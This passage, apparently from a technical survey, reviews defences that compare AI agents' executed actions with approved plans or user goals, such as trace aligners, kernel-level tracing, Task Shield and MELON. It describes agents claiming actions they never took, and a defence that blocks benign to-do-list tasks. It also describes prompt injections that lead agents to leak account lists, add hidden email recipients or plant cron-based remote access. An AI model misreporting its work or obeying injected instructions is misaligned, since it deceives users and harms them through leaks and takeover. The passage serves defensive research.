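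There also appears to be little research on this part of the problem. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that the smallest share of contributions went to requirements, which means settling what an agent should do, and the largest to testing.

### AgentKernel's plan and trace aligner

AgentKernel records the parameters, timing and result of every tool call in a trace that nobody can edit, and signs the trace with a key that the agent can't reach. In the last part of the execution layer, an aligner compares the trace with the agent's stated plan and reports missing, extra and reordered steps.

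The aligner also reports actions that the agent claims but never performed. If the agent tells the employee it emailed the receipt but the trace contains no email, the aligner should flag the claim. This is useful because an employee who reads only the agent's summary has no other way to notice.

A related deterministic check in AgentLTL extracts the names, file paths and numbers from an agent's final answer and requires each of them to appear in some tool's output. This would catch an invented reference number but not a false claim to have paid 500 dollars to ACME-001, because both values appear in the invoice the agent read.

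Zou and colleagues report no test of the aligner, so nobody knows how many deviations it would find or how many false alarms it would raise. They also don't give a rule for matching a sentence in a plan to a tool call. They state that the aligner detects mismatches but doesn't block them.

I think the larger weakness is the choice of reference.

The aligner checks the trace against the agent's own plan, not against what the user approved. An agent that has followed the injected sentence can write a plan that includes the outside recipient, and the trace will then match the plan. To catch this, the software would have to compare the trace with a specification that the user approved before the agent read the invoice.

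### Honest agents that leave their own plans

Comparing an agent's actions with its plan would also raise many alarms when nobody is attacking. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry it out step by step on four benchmarks covering websites, programming and simulated household tasks. Rule-based software checked whether the agent had completed all the declared steps in order, ignoring any extra actions.

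In ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, most runs failed this check. The share of runs that kept to the plan ranged from 12.1% to 67.9%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but its results table includes lower figures. Agents kept to longer plans much less often. With Qwen3.6 on WebArena, a set of web tasks, they kept to 59.1% of plans with four or five steps and 5.4% of plans with more than ten.

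Some of these failures may come from the matching rules, which differ between benchmarks. But a diff that also reported extra actions would flag even more runs. An operator who gets alarms on most ordinary tasks will probably stop reading them.

Software can instead force the agent to follow the structure of its plan. When Oota and colleagues did this, task success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the programming tasks. Following a plan doesn't explain the whole gain on the household tasks, because the best method there also tried several plans and kept the most promising result. That method doesn't suit actions such as payments, because an agent can't make several and keep the best one.

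### Linking model output to kernel events

Comparing what was approved with what was executed requires a trustworthy record of effects, but a log of tool calls leaves out whatever a script does after it starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims to connect an agent's intent with its actions by combining two records. It uses eBPF programs to copy the text that passes between the agent and its model while the encryption library holds it unencrypted. It also records kernel events such as starting programs, opening files and connecting to servers.

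The software links the two records with three clues:

- The process that acted is the agent or one of its descendants.
- The event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second model then evaluates whether the combined trace looks suspicious. The recording and linking follow fixed rules, but the model infers the risk.

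In one test, an agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the actions as an attack with high confidence because they didn't fit the agent's stated goal, but the agent had already sent the file by then.

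AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues present only case studies, so they give no detection or false-alarm rates to compare with those of other systems.

The links break when an effect comes later or from an unrelated process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hijacked agent that adds an entry to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. An hour later, cron starts a script that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The script isn't a descendant of the agent's process, and the time window has long since closed.

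AgentLoupe handles this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model and passing it on. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs that file. In the cron test, the label linked the attacker's connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In another test, it linked a command to an instruction that an agent had written into a settings file during an earlier session.

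The extra time was 4.5% to 8.0% on three tasks. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost, and their evidence is limited to case studies.

### Checking actions against the user's goal

Other systems skip the specification and compare each proposed action directly with the user's request. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, December 2024) describes an early one, which tests whether an action serves the user's task, not whether it looks harmful. A model extracts the instructions from every message and scores how much each contributes to the user's goals, from 0 to 1. If a tool call contributes nothing, the software blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's goals. An email to Bob would fail this test if the user had asked for an email to Alice.

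On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. Benign utility was 73.20% with Task Shield and 69.07% without it. These figures come from one run per task on a model that is now old, and Jia and colleagues warn that attacks designed to fool the scoring model might succeed more often.

The scoring rule could also miss a hidden outside recipient on the invoice email to the colleague. That email still contributes to the user's goal, so its score could well be above zero. Comparing the arguments one by one would catch the extra address.

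*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the same agent. The second run receives everything the tools returned, but instead of the user's request it gets a neutral prompt to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs propose much the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so the software stops the agent before the call runs.

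The software turns each call into a short description and uses a learned model to measure how similar two descriptions are. A similarity score above 0.8 counts as a match. For emails, it compares only the recipients, since an attacker's message may be worded differently each time.

MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. Benign utility fell from 80.41% to 68.04%, and the second run roughly doubled the cost of using the model. MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, all of which asked the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests really are dangerous. That's fair, but people do keep to-do lists, and an agent that always stops at such requests can't help with them.

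They also examined 66 attacks that got through on three models. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal was to make the agent write something, such as a recommendation for an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare.

The paper's title calls the defence provable, which refers to a version that uses many neutral prompts and averages the results. With n prompts, the chance of an error is at most

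exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity score for the type of run in question. With 100 prompts and a gap of 0.2 between θ and μ, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The bound assumes that the prompts make independent errors. They probably don't, because the same model reads the same text each time. An attacker who finds text that lowers the average score below the threshold also removes the guarantee.

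### Correct output from a harmful program

Checking only that an agent delivered what the user wanted can miss forbidden actions. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SINGED* with "functional counterfeits", programs that produce the right output but also do something forbidden. A counterfeit might redact a document correctly while sending the original to someone else. The idea came from a real case where someone copied an OpenAI redaction tool on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and added code that stole information.

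In each trial, an agent had to choose among three similar programs, one of them a counterfeit, and could read their code before running one. In the main comparison of 20 models, agents completed 1,412 of 1,500 tasks. They ran the counterfeit in 167 trials, and because its output was correct every time, checking only the outputs would not have detected any of these runs.

If two runs have the same request, input and output, a judge that sees nothing else can only guess which was harmful, however carefully it checks the output. Xu, Liang and colleagues could tell such runs apart because their sandbox also logged events such as network requests and writes outside the target folder.

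They also tested whether agents chose better when told to compare all three programs first. Here the agents compared candidate tools before use, not approved actions with executed ones.

| Test | Hidden effects when the agent only deliberated | Hidden effects when it compared all the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code at various depths | 34 of 216 | 9 of 216 |
| Two kinds of task held back from the main tests | 26 of 60 | 25 of 60 |

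Comparing the programs helped a lot in the first test and made almost no difference in the second. Seven models never ran a counterfeit when they could choose a safe program instead, but they ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only program offered.

A comparison of approved and executed effects doesn't depend on which program the agent chooses. If the user approved reading one document and writing one redacted copy, a network connection is an extra effect whichever program opened it. SINGED didn't test this comparison as a defence, but its event log shows that a sandbox can supply the necessary evidence if it records the right events.

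### Cases a diff can't settle

Some requests are so vague that the software has little to compare the agent's actions with. "Sort out the unpaid invoices" could justify paying them, disputing them or writing to the suppliers. A specification broad enough to allow all of these would also allow many harmful actions, while a narrow one would require the employee to make most of the decisions in advance.

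The diff also flags legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. If the bank rejects the payment because the supplier's name has changed, a good agent will look up the new name, and the diff will report an extra action. A company could allow extra reads and hold only extra changes for approval. But reads aren't always harmless, and Kairos's treatment of web requests reflects this.

The diff can't show effects that are missing from the trace. For example, the supplier's bank could forward the money, or a colleague's mail software could forward the receipt automatically. AgentLoupe's labels recover some delayed effects on the same machine, but they don't follow data into an outside company's systems.

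The employee may also approve something harmful, such as a payment to the attacker's account. If the agent then makes that payment, the diff is empty, so an empty diff, like a valid signature, is no evidence that the approval was wise.

### Before or after the effects take place

Software can run the comparison before an effect becomes permanent or afterwards. In the invoice example, a diff that runs before the email goes out can hold it until the employee removes the outside address. If the diff runs an hour later, it can only detect that a stranger has the receipt. Some effects can be repaired, as when Railway restored PocketOS's database, but disclosing an account number to a stranger can't be undone.

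The software can identify an extra, altered or reordered action as soon as the agent proposes it, but it can't report the receipt as missing until the agent has finished working. AgentLTL likewise checks what it can before each tool call and waits until the run is over to check rules about things that must eventually happen.

Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to violations on artificial tasks with simple arithmetic tools. One blocked the call and warned the agent, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance with the procedure for five of seven models. The other ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and it gave the worst results for four of the seven because agents had no chance to recover. The tests involved no attackers, and letting a repeated call through, though sensible for correcting honest mistakes, would be a poor way to stop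 theft.

A comparison made before execution also often has to use the proposed call instead of its effects. The call may name a script without showing what it will do, and the bank may do something different from what the agent requested. Staging partly solves this, because the software can compare staged file changes with the approval before applying them. For a payment, the software can compare the outgoing request with the approval before releasing it, then check the bank's receipt against the approval once the money has moved.
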